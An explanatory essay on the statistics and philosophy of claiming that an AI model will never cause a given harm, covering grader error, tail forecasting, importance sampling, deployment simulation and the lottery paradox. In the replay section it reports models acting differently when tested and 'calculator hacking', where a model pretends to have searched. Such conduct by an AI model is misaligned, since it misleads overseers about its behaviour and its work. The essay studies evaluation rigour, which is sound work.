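Suppose a model fails on one query in 10,000, and the developer runs 30,000 tests. She should expect three failures. With a perfect grader, the chance of a clean report is e⁻³, or 5%. If the grader catches only 60% of failures, she should expect it to report 1.8, and the chance of a clean report rises to e⁻¹·⁸, or 17%. If she ignores the missed failures, she will announce a bound of one in 10,000, but her tests support only one in 6,000. With this grader, the number of clean tests required per interaction rises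 from 58 to 97, and a claim about a year of the sampling assistant's traffic requires about 36 trillion clean tests.

This case is mild because the grader misses failures at random. If the grader never detects harmful instructions in Welsh, s is zero for those answers and no number of tests will reveal them.

To measure s, the developer needs known failures, and there may not be many for a rare harm. If the grader catches all 50 that she has, it could still miss about 6% of failures like those, by the same reasoning as before. The new model may also fail in ways that the 50 examples don't cover. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that corrections for grader error can go badly wrong when a weak grader's accuracy differs from one model to another.

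The usual correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for accuracy scores, also does nothing for a clean report. Applied to failures, it is

estimated failure rate = (share flagged − f)/(s − f),

where f is the share of harmless answers that the grader flags by mistake. If the grader flags nothing and f is zero, the estimate is zero whether the grader catches 99% of failures or 10%. The developer has to correct the upper bound instead.

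She could make the grader more sensitive so that it misses fewer failures, but it would then flag more harmless answers. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, show how false positives can outnumber true ones when a condition is rare. For a disorder that affects one baby in 250,000, a false-positive rate of one in 13,000 makes about 95% of positive results wrong. In a billion tests of the sampling assistant, a grader with that false-positive rate would flag about 77,000 harmless answers, along with an average of one real failure. Somebody would have to read all the flagged answers and recognize the real failure among them.

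## Can failures too rare for testing be forecast?

Counting failures treats every refusal the same, even though one refused query may have had a one-in-ten chance of getting the harmful answer and another a one-in-a-billion chance. A developer who knew those chances could learn something about future failures from a test that contained none. She might then avoid running the trillions of failure-free tests she would need if she only counted failures.

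Jones and colleagues built a forecasting method on this idea. It starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour. A tester can estimate this by sending the same query many times, but she can't learn much about probabilities far below 1% from 100 answers. For one particular text, software can calculate the exact probability by multiplying the model's probabilities for each token. This works even if the probability is one in a trillion and nobody has ever seen the model write that text. But the calculation leaves out every other version of the text, including the same instructions in a different word order.

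### Extending the tail

Suppose a tester ranks 1,000 queries by elicitation probability. The highest value roughly estimates the highest in any batch of 1,000, and the tenth highest roughly estimates the highest in a batch of 100. She wants to estimate the highest value in a batch of 100,000, which is probably higher than any in her test.

To estimate it, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

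ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. They then assume that among the highest scores, the share of queries scoring above ψ falls exponentially. If S(ψ) is that share, then

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. This is a straight line, and they find a and b by fitting it to the ten highest scores in the test. One query in n scores above the point where S(ψ) = 1/n, so the forecast score for the worst of n queries is −(ln n + b)/a. The last step is to turn that score back into a probability.

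Every tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −ln p by the same factor, which is 0.7 in the invented example below. The first two rows come from the test, and the rest are extrapolated from the line.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance that the worst query gets the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 14 | 8 in 10 million |
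| 10,000 | 9.8 | 6 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 1.6 | 1 in 5 |

No query this tester has seen has more than a one-in-a-million chance of getting the harmful answer. She should still expect a billion queries to include one that gets it about a fifth of the time.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. For many kinds of data, these values follow one of three patterns, and the straight line corresponds to the one called the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues argue informally that it should apply here, but their main evidence is that it predicts well. A Gumbel distribution has no upper limit, so on the fitted line the worst query keeps getting worse as n grows. The method assumes this from the start, so it can't support a never claim by forecasting that the system is free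 of the failure.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries meant to draw out harmful information. They split these into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000, so they could check each forecast against the actual worst query. They did this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and for the base models behind them.

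The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, missed by 2.4, a factor of about 250. The Gumbel forecasts came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that 72% and the 1.7 average describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so the method is usually fairly accurate but sometimes very wrong. Forecasts improved with larger test sets, and 86% of those from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten.

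The direction of the error also matters, because an underestimate gives the developer false confidence. The Gumbel forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell-curve forecasts. The Gumbel method is better here because it leans towards overestimates, but about a third of its forecasts still made the worst query look safer than it was.

A claim that a system will never cause a given harm depends on the chance of even one failure, which Jones and colleagues also forecast. They used 1,000 test queries to predict the chance of at least one harmful output in deployments of up to 500,000 queries. Their predictions were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 20.

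Most of these experiments used the probability that the model would output one fixed sentence. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any answer that contained a telltale keyword as a success. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about when the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

These forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may find new uses for it. The researchers also never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast about a billion queries would take a billion queries. They expect the method to carry over to that scale with only slightly more extrapolation on the plot, which seems optimistic.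 Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending a line fitted to ten points by six orders of magnitude, and a billion queries may include kinds that the first 1,000 didn't.

### Importance sampling

Estimating a small elicitation probability by repeated sampling requires many answers. A tester needs about a million to see ten failures at a rate of one in 100,000. Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing answers from a substitute model that produces the harm often, then correcting for the difference between the two models.

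Suppose there are only two harmful answers to some query. The deployed model gives answer A with a probability of 9 in a million and answer B with a probability of 1 in a million, so its total chance of harm is 10 in a million. The substitute gives A 30% of the time and B 20% of the time. In 1,000 answers from the substitute, a tester should expect about 300 As and 200 Bs. She gives each one a weight, which is its probability under the deployed model divided by its probability under the substitute. The weight is 0.000009/0.3 = 0.00003 for A, 0.000001/0.2 = 0.000005 for B, and zero for every harmless answer. The average weight is

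(300 × 0.00003 + 200 × 0.000005) / 1,000 = 0.00001,

or 10 in a million, which is correct. With 1,000 answers, the typical random error is about 4% of the estimate. Sampling the deployed model directly would take about 57 million answers to do as well. (With two harmful answers the tester could simply have looked up their probabilities, but a real query has far too many harmful answers to list.)

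The estimate can also be misleading. Suppose there is a third harmful answer, C, which the deployed model gives 5 times in a million and the substitute only once in a million. The true total is then 15 in a million. If the tester repeated the exercise many times, her estimates would average 15 in a million. But in 999 of every 1,000 repetitions she would never see C, and would report about 10 in a million. If the substitute could not produce C at all, even the average would be too low. The technique works only if the substitute fails in all the ways the deployed model does.

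Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to five fairly small open models with safety training. To show why it was needed, they first sent each model the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without tricks to get around the safeguards, and took one greedy answer to each. Then they sampled 10,000 answers to each request and had a judge model decide which were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
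|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B failed on one request out of 313 in the greedy test and on about 56 after repeated sampling. A short test can even rank models wrongly. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more after 1,000 samples per request.

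Mistakes by the judge could account for some of the increase. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, then 10,000 harmless answers to the same request have a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge raised false alarms less often than this, at least on that model's answers.

Importance sampling matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. That makes a large study practical, but the reduction is small compared with the difference between the number of answers in a test and in a deployment. If supporting a claim takes 21 trillion clean tests, a twentyfold reduction still leaves about a trillion. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside evaluators often don't have. The experiments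 covered only single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering.

### Five nines

Kim and colleagues used importance sampling on the queries instead of the answers, to check for "five-nines" reliability (99.999% success, or one failure in 100,000). Their queries were the school maths problems with changeable names and numbers. The software starts with random versions of a problem, records which names and numbers appear in failures, and draws those more often in the next round. Weights like those in the example above then correct for the uneven sampling.

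The method needed far fewer tests than random sampling when failures were concentrated in a few versions of a problem. In the best case, it reached the same precision with 156 times fewer tests. It saved almost none when failures were common and spread out. It also revealed differences between models that all looked nearly perfect. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 0.061%.

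The method has to find some failures before it can look for more like them. If a round finds none, the software goes on sampling as before. Several combinations of model and problem had no failures at all, and for these Kim and colleagues could report only a range for the failure rate, from zero to 5.3 × 10⁻⁶. Their intervals have 99% confidence, with 0.5% left over at each end, so a million clean draws give an upper limit of

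−ln(0.005) / 1,000,000 ≈ 5.3 × 10⁻⁶.

This is the rule of three with a stricter confidence level. So when no test fails, which is the result a developer claiming "never" hopes for, the more advanced method is no better than counting clean tests. At a billion queries a day, the limit would allow 5,300 failures.

The million draws also included repeated answers. To save computing, Kim and colleagues stored between 16 and 40 answers to each of about 100,000 versions of a problem and drew from that store repeatedly. A wrong answer that isn't in the store can't turn up, however many times they draw. Counting each version as one test would raise the limit tenfold to 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is too high to establish five nines. This probably overstates the limit, since each version had several answers, but the published limit is probably too low.

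### Replaying real conversations

The queries in these experiments came from researchers and their software. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used queries from real users instead. The researchers, working at OpenAI, took people's conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next answer. A grading model then checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about the use of tools. After the release, the researchers graded real conversations with the new model in the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour in the two sets.

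The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four ChatGPT deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business accounts, outside developers' traffic, conversations with attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.

Replaying real conversations also reduces the problem of models behaving differently when tested. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The share for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the share for real ones.

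The forecasts were good by some measures. Over 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between models, the forecast got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

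The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because the actual rates for GPT-5.4 ran from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000 answers, and a forecaster could get a high correlation just by knowing which behaviours are common. The data did not support Williams and colleagues' advance prediction that their method would beat a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

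Williams and colleagues' largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. At a billion answers a day, that would be 352,000 cases instead of 17,000. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a better guess. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and live environments, and have since fixed part of the problem. Overall, their forecasts were too low for 12 of the 20 behaviours.

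These forecasts cover known kinds of misbehaviour, but a developer also has to worry about kinds that nobody has thought of. Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% (exactly 2.86 × 10⁻⁵) or more. They assumed that their audit would catch any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. In a sample of 700,000 conversations, a behaviour at the threshold rate would appear 20 times on average and would have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They allowed for up to ten new behaviours, which brings the total chance of missing one to 5%.

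The audit found no new behaviour, as predicted. Much here depends on the assumption about the audit, and there is little evidence for it. In a retrospective check, the audit would have caught calculator hacking before release, but that is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

Even if the assumption holds, a new behaviour could occur almost 28,600 times a day in a billion daily answers without reaching the threshold. ChatGPT's current traffic is probably nearer 4.4 billion messages a day, which would raise the figure to about 126,000. Williams and colleagues say a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. The chance of it appearing there is about 10%. At a billion conversations a day, such a failure would happen about 100 times daily.

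### Rare among which prompts?

All these probabilities depend on where the queries come from. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent ChatGPT traffic with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Both sets are ordinary chatbot conversations, and other choices of prompts can make a much bigger difference.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called RareTrap that makes the choice of prompt distribution explicit. The paper covers two ways a model can waste computing power: writing at least 20,000 tokens in response to a short prompt, and repeating itself almost endlessly. The software turns random numbers into 40-token prompts using the vocabulary of a second model, the surrogate, so a different surrogate gives a different distribution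 of prompts.

RareTrap starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 10% that produce the most extreme responses. It then generates variations on those prompts and repeats the selection until enough responses cross the threshold for the rare behaviour. For the model Qwen3-14B, reaching severe repetition took three rounds of selection, and about 41% of the final batch crossed the threshold. The estimated probability was therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.41, or about 0.0004, and the estimate required 3,700 responses.

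The estimate could change greatly with the surrogate. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 wrote at least 20,000 tokens in response to 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but only 0.93% of those built from the vocabulary of a small Qwen model. The first probability was 59 times the second, although the model, behaviour and threshold were the same. Neither is wrong, because they apply to different sets of prompts. Eshra and colleagues say that readers should take their figures as controlled comparisons, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

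A developer who says that a failure has a one-in-a-billion chance has to specify which queries the figure covers. Even rewording a single question can change the chance of failure. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" When another model reworded the question, without trying to get around any safeguard, one version had a 19% chance of getting a harmful answer.

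### Could a forecast support a never claim?

A forecast can refute a claim that a system will never cause a given harm much more easily than it can support one. Suppose a developer forecasts 365 harmful answers over the next year, and the forecast is too high by a factor of 20, the average error that Jones and colleagues found for the chance of any failure. The developer should still expect about 18 harmful answers, so even this rough forecast is enough to warn that the claim is almost certainly false.

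A forecast of only 0.05 failures over the year would give the never claim a 95% chance of being true. But if this forecast is too low by a factor of 20, she should expect one failure, and the claim is more likely false than true. To keep the 95% chance despite such an error, she would need to forecast about 0.0026 failures in 365 billion queries, or an average elicitation probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. Nobody has checked forecasts of probabilities anywhere near that low.

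Developers can use these methods to estimate, with a wide margin of error, how often a known failure occurs among a stated kind of query, and to get a warning when failures are likely. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability during a deployment, so that a developer can anticipate a failure and fix the problem before the first harmful answer. This is probably more useful for preventing harm than a claim that the harm will never occur, which these methods don't support.

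A test could support a never claim if the failure rate had only a few possible values. The filtered assistant's rate is zero if the filter works and one in a million if it is faulty. A faulty filter would have only a 5% chance of passing three million tests, so a pass would reduce the probability that the filter is faulty from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. The never claim would then be very probable for a deployment of any size. But the developer would have to know that no other rate was possible. A filter that let through one harmful answer in a trillion would almost certainly pass the same tests, and it would have a 31% chance of failing within a year. To rule that out, she would have to know how the filter works.

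## Does a very high probability justify a flat assertion?

A developer who has worked out that a never claim is 99.9% likely to be true still has to decide whether she may simply say it. On the statistical view she may, provided that 99.9% is probable enough. To make this precise, supporters of the view choose a threshold t, somewhere below 1, and adopt a rule:

a person is justified in believing a claim if, and only if, its probability on her evidence is at least t.

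According to the Lockean thesis, a person is justified in believing a claim when its probability is high enough, given their evidence. The thesis is named after John Locke, who wrote in the seventeenth century that people should match the firmness of their beliefs to the strength of their evidence. If people may flatly assert whatever they are justified in believing, a high enough probability also justifies a flat assertion.

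Suppose t is 0.99. Any single answer from the sampling assistant is harmless with a probability of 0.999999999, and a conversation of 20 prompts is nearly as safe. The developer may therefore tell a user, "This conversation will not cause the harm." A claim about N queries has a probability of about e^(−N/1,000,000,000), which is at least 0.99 only if

N ≤ −ln(0.99) × 1,000,000,000 ≈ 10 million.

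At a billion queries a day, ten million queries arrive in 14.4 minutes. A claim that the system will never cause the harm falls below the threshold if it covers any longer period.

The filtered assistant, by contrast, has a 999 in 1,000 chance of never failing, however long the deployment lasts. Its developer may therefore claim that it will never fail over a period of one year or even fifty years.

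These verdicts seem sensible individually, but together they can permit a claim that is probably false. Suppose the developer of the sampling assistant divides tomorrow into 144 ten-minute stretches. Each has a 99.3% chance of passing without a harmful answer, so she may assert that it will. Once she has made all 144 assertions, she has told the public that the whole day will be free of harmful answers, and the chance of that is only 37%.

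### The lottery paradox

The philosopher Henry Kyburg raised this difficulty in the 1960s with the example of a lottery. Martin Smith, in *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified*, sets it out with 10,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Someone knows that the draw has taken place but hasn't heard the result, and she reasons as follows:

1. Ticket 1 has a 99.99% chance of having lost, so I am justified in believing that it has lost.
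2. The same goes for every other ticket, because they all have the same odds.
3. If each of several claims is justified, so is the claim that all of them are true. So I am justified in believing that every ticket has lost.
4. I also know that one ticket has won.
5. So I am justified in believing a contradiction.

Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the lottery can always have more tickets. A threshold of 0.99 produces the contradiction in a lottery with 100 tickets, and a threshold of 0.999999999 produces it in one with a billion.

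Unlike a lottery with a guaranteed winner, the sampling assistant could get through a year without a failure. But the chance of that is practically zero, so a developer who combined her 365 billion justified claims about single answers would conclude that the assistant won't fail all year, which is almost as absurd as the contradiction in the lottery case.

Philosophers disagree about which step to reject. Kyburg and many others reject step 3, the principle of conjunction closure. Anyone who holds the statistical view must reject it too, because a conjunction of many probable claims can be very improbable. The developer may then be justified in making each of her claims but not in asserting them all together, which many people find hard to accept.

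Others, including Smith, reject step 1. They say that long odds alone never justify believing that a ticket has lost, so they give up the threshold rule.

A smaller group holds that a person can justifiably believe of some lottery tickets that they have lost, but not of too many at once. On this view the developer could promise ten minutes without a failure, but each promise would reduce how many more she could justifiably make. Smith objects that two beliefs with exactly the same support would then differ in justification just because she formed one of them first.

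Another response is to drop flat beliefs and talk only about probabilities. The claim that ticket 1 has lost gets 0.9999, the claim that tickets 1 and 2 have both lost gets 0.9998, and so on down to zero for all 10,000. Smith agrees that these numbers are consistent but says they don't show where the reasoning went wrong. A developer can publish a probability instead of saying "never", but this avoids the flat assertion without settling when anyone may make one.

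### Why "your ticket has lost" sounds wrong

Whatever the best solution to the paradox is, people hesitate to make flat assertions based on odds alone. In *Two accounts of assertion*, Martin Smith (2022) imagines telling Bruce, who is waiting for a lottery result, "Your ticket has lost." Bruce would naturally assume that the speaker had heard the result or had inside information. If he then found out that the speaker had only considered the odds, he might well think the speaker should have kept quiet.

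A member of the public who hears a company say that its assistant will never explain how to make chlorine gas is in much the same position as Bruce. She will probably assume the company knows of something that prevents it, such as a filter that engineers have checked. If the company has only calculated that such an explanation is very unlikely, it has misled her, even if the calculation is correct.

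Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of the knowledge norm of assertion, holds that "One must: assert p only if one knows p" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, 2007). Most philosophers accept that nobody can know from the odds alone that a lottery ticket has lost, so under this rule nobody may assert it on that basis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* compares asserting something without knowing it to giving an order without the authority to give it. The rule also explains why "How do you know?" is a fair challenge to an assertion, and why it sounds absurd to say "It will never happen, but I don't know that it won't."

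This rule is demanding for a developer. Knowledge requires truth, so if the assistant gives one harmful answer in the last week of a year-long deployment, the developer never knew that it wouldn't give one, and she broke the rule on the day she made the claim. Defenders of the rule can add that she had a good excuse for breaking it.

Smith prefers the rule that speakers must assert only what they justifiably believe, and he supports it with an example of how people take assertions back. He imagines pointing to a couch in a shop and saying that it is red, after which Bruce tells him that a red light is shining on it. Smith should withdraw the assertion, but if Bruce said he should never have made it, Smith would protest that he couldn't have known about the light. Bruce would be right under the knowledge norm, because a person fooled by the lighting never knew the couch's colour. Under the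 justified-belief rule, Smith did nothing wrong until he heard about the light.

Suppose, similarly, that a careful developer's engineers examine the filter thoroughly and find it sound, and she announces that the assistant will never cause the harm. Months later, a hardware fault that nobody had any reason to suspect lets a harmful answer through. Under Smith's rule, she has to withdraw the claim but doesn't have to admit that it was wrong to make it. This seems fairer than the knowledge norm's verdict. It also depends on the quality of her evidence when she spoke, which she could control, rather than on what happened afterwards.

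Jennifer Lackey's rule is slightly different in that, as Smith reports it, the speaker doesn't have to believe what she says, as long as it is reasonable for her to believe it. This fits companies rather well, since a spokesperson may read out a statement about a filter without having her own opinion about the filter. But the rule still requires good reasons, so a developer can't use it to get by with weaker evidence, and whether a very high probability is a good enough reason matters just as much.

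### Smith's case against lottery beliefs

A supporter of the statistical view can accept the justified-belief rule and still defend asserting "your ticket has lost". On this view, the belief is justified because its probability is 0.9999, so the assertion is proper even if it sounds odd. Smith therefore needs separate reasons to think that lottery beliefs are unjustified. Kyburg's side rejects conjunction closure, which the lottery paradox relies on, so Smith gives arguments that don't depend on it.

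One of these starts from ordinary justified beliefs. Someone walks into a room, sees what looks like a red wall, and believes that the wall is red. If she didn't know this, there must be some unusual explanation, such as a hidden red light or sudden colour blindness. By contrast, someone who believes that a lottery ticket has lost, based only on the odds, doesn't know this even if the draw was fair, the ticket did lose, and nothing unusual happened. Smith proposes that a justified belief must at least be one that *could* be knowledge if conditions were right, and a belief based only on odds fails this test.

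The sampling developer also doesn't know beforehand that a particular conversation will be harmless, even if it turns out to be and the assistant works exactly as she described. She can know that the conversation is very unlikely to cause the harm.

A supporter of the statistical view could reply that odds are the kind of evidence that justifies a belief without giving knowledge. Smith answers that a person can't pursue justified belief and knowledge as separate goals. Similarly, a runner who wants to win in the fastest possible time should do exactly the same things as one who only wants to finish in the fastest possible time, though the second goal is easier to achieve. If the two goals could be pursued separately for lottery beliefs, someone who had only the odds would have to weigh the value of having a justified belief against the drawback that it isn't knowledge. Smith thinks nobody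 forms beliefs this way, which seems true.

Smith also argues that someone who is justified in believing a claim should be surprised to learn that it is false. But improbable events often aren't surprising. A 12-sided die, a 10-sided die and a 6-sided die have a one in 720 chance of landing on 11, 7 and 4 respectively, but nobody should be surprised if they do, because the dice have to land somehow. Likewise, some ticket had to win, and nobody should be surprised to hear that it was ticket 6255. A person may *feel* surprised when her own ticket wins, but she had no better reason to expect it to lose than any other ticket.

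This argument applies less clearly to the sampling assistant, because it does not have to produce a harmful answer. In a trial of 1,000 queries, the chance of any failure would be one in a million. Such a failure would be more like a shuffled pack of cards coming out sorted by suit, which Smith accepts could count as surprising. In a day of a billion queries, the average is one failure, so a developer who understood the figures would not be surprised by it.

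Smith also argues that a justified belief should offer some resistance to evidence against it. Suppose the person who believes that ticket 5472 has lost overhears one stranger telling another that it won. She should now believe that it won, as firmly as she would believe anything else the stranger said. Smith concludes that her original belief had no justification, because it offered no resistance to the new evidence.

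But the stranger's remark is such strong evidence because there are so many tickets. A mistaken stranger could have named any losing ticket, so would have been very unlikely to name 5472. If strangers are right 99% of the time and their mistakes are spread evenly over the losing tickets, the remark makes it 99% likely that 5472 won, however large the lottery is.

Reports of harmful answers are different because, when failures are as rare as the sampling assistant's, even a good grader raises far more false alarms than true ones. An answer that it flags is still almost certainly harmless. A belief based on odds therefore holds up very well against contrary evidence here, so the argument doesn't show that the developer's belief about a single answer is unjustified.

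Smith needs only one of his arguments to succeed, and the one about knowledge seems the hardest for the sampling developer to answer. He also argues that an improbable error can still be a serious risk if it could easily have happened (a failure of modal safety) or if it could have happened without anything abnormal occurring (a lack of normic support).

If Smith is right, even the filtered assistant's 99.9% probability may not justify saying "never". Suppose the developer's only evidence is that one in every 1,000 filters of this type is faulty. Her filter is like a ticket in a 1,000-ticket lottery, and she has no more right to say that it is sound than to say that such a ticket has lost. The threshold rule would still permit her to say "never". To satisfy Smith, she would need evidence about her own filter, such as a report from an engineer who had taken it apart.

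### Could the problem be only conversational?

Hill and Schechter, in *Hawthorne's Lottery Puzzle and the Nature of Belief*, think that people can often know that a lottery ticket will lose, and that they often say so. In one of their examples, Dan is working out whether he can afford a sailboat and wonders whether to allow for winning the lottery. It doesn't sound odd when his friend Jerry tells him to get serious because they both know he isn't going to win.

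Now suppose that Mary has one of ten million tickets for a prize of $5 million, and someone offers her a penny for it. The ticket is worth 50 cents on average, or fifty times the offer. Her friend Carol has evidence as good as Jerry's that the ticket will lose, but she would be wrong to tell Mary that it will, because if Mary believed her, she would sell the ticket for far too little.

Hill and Schechter explain the difference with a conversational rule in the spirit of the philosopher Paul Grice. Asserting a claim suggests that it is more relevant to the listener's needs than anything else the speaker is justified in believing. Dan can ignore his tiny chance of winning because it makes no practical difference to whether he can afford the boat, but Mary can't ignore hers because it is the only reason to keep the ticket, so Carol should tell her about it. This explanation doesn't depend on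 whether Carol knows that the ticket will lose, and she may well know it.

The same rule can explain Bruce's reaction. If the speaker knew only the odds, the odds would have been the relevant thing to mention. By saying flatly that the ticket has lost, the speaker suggests having better evidence. So the oddness of the remark doesn't settle whether a belief based on odds is justified, and Smith's case has to rest on his other arguments.

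Whether a developer should flatly say "never" depends partly on the audience. A user who wants a pancake recipe is like Dan, and telling her that the conversation won't produce instructions for chlorine gas is probably harmless. A regulator deciding whether to require a second filter is like Mary, and needs to know the small probability because she will multiply it by billions of queries. Hill and Schechter themselves note that treating tiny probabilities as zero is unsafe when very many possible outcomes each have a small chance, which is the regulator's situation. A flat "never" could mislead her even if the developer were justified in believing it.

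### Can weak evidence be enough?

Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) go much further in *Assertion is Weak*, arguing that people constantly assert things they don't know, and sometimes things they think are more likely false than true. If Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery and nobody else has more than one, a colleague who is asked who will win can reply "It'll be Claire," although her chance of winning is only one in four.

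Their most useful example is a party host who has 98 acceptances, where each guest independently has a 1% chance of not turning up. Someone asks how many guests there will be, and the host says "Ninety-eight." This sounds fine, but the chance that all 98 will come is only 37%, the same as the chance that the sampling assistant gets through a day without a failure. If the host can say "ninety-eight", it isn't obvious why the developer can't say "no harmful answers tomorrow".

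Mandelkern and Dorst answer that speakers balance accuracy against informativeness, and that the right balance depends on the setting. A shopper who asks a clerk where the squash is wants a helpful pointer, not a guarantee, but a witness under oath shouldn't say whatever she happens to think. The party's caterer is closer to the shopper, since an error of one guest hardly matters. People who hear a safety announcement rely on it to be exactly right, and a single harmful answer makes "no harmful answers" false. So a developer can't justify a weakly supported "never" claim by pointing out that people make weakly supported assertions all the time. On this view, she may say what she believes only if her belief meets the standard of accuracy her audience expects.

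Their paper also suggests a reason to be especially careful with flat safety claims. Even when weak evidence is enough to justify an assertion, it sounds wrong to say "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life that she lost." Mandelkern and Dorst tentatively propose that a speaker making an assertion has to act as if she were absolutely certain. If so, the public can't tell from a developer's "never" whether the evidence behind it is weak or strong.

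### What a mistake would cost

If the right standard of accuracy depends on the audience, it probably also depends on how much they would lose by relying on a false claim. The philosopher of science Richard Rudner made a similar argument in 1953, which philosophers call the argument from inductive risk. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept one, and that decision should depend on how serious a mistake would be. She should want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

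It can be turned into a threshold. Let G be the good that a claim does if it is true, and L the loss that it causes if it is false, both compared with saying nothing. If the claim has probability q, making it does more good than harm on average when

qG > (1 − q)L, which means q > L/(L + G).

Suppose that a true "never" claim would be worth $1 million to the public, because people could use the assistant without paying for unnecessary checks. If a false claim would cost them $99 million, the threshold is 99/100, or 0.99, and the filtered assistant's 0.999 is high enough. If a false claim would cost $10 billion, the threshold rises to about 0.9999, and 0.999 is too low. Testing could still justify the claim, since three million tests without a failure would raise its probability to about 0.99995.

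L is the additional harm caused by the false reassurance, such as the harm that a school fails to prevent because it believed the developer and switched off its own filter. L excludes any harm that would have occurred even if the developer had said nothing.

The threshold also depends on whose gains go into G. If the developer added $9 million of her own extra profit to G in the example with a $99 million loss, the threshold would fall from 0.99 to about 0.91. The more money she made from saying "never", the less evidence she would need. That can't be a good standard for public claims about safety, so the calculation should probably leave her profits out.

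Some people who accept that stakes matter deny that they change what a person is justified in believing. In an example from Hill and Schechter, Jill has just seen someone who looks exactly like Jack in Providence, and he smiled back when she waved. She is entitled to say that she knows Jack isn't in New York. But she wouldn't stake her children's lives on it, and she would be right not to. On their view, the stakes affect what Jill may take for granted when making a decision, not whether she knows where Jack is. A developer who agreed with them could keep her belief that the filter is sound, but she should still disclose the remaining chance that it isn't to people making high-stakes decisions.

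### Does any threshold survive a billion queries a day?

If each query independently has a failure probability of p, the probability that a never claim is true stays above the threshold t only while the number of queries, N, is at most −ln(t)/p, which is finite for any t between 0 and 1. The table gives the longest period a never claim can cover at each threshold, assuming a billion queries a day.

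| Threshold | Sampling assistant | Filtered assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 hours | No limit |
| 90% | 2.5 hours | No limit |
| 99% | 14.5 minutes | No limit |
| 99.9% | 86 seconds | No limit |
| 99.99% | 8.6 seconds | 9.1 seconds |
| 99.9999% | 0.09 seconds | 0.09 seconds |

Even a threshold of 50%, which is hardly a standard of evidence, doesn't permit the claim that the sampling assistant will never fail during one full day. The filtered assistant has a 99.9% chance of never failing, so any threshold up to 99.9% permits the same claim about it for any length of time. Above 99.9%, the chance of a faulty filter becomes too large to ignore, and claims about the two assistants are almost equally restricted.

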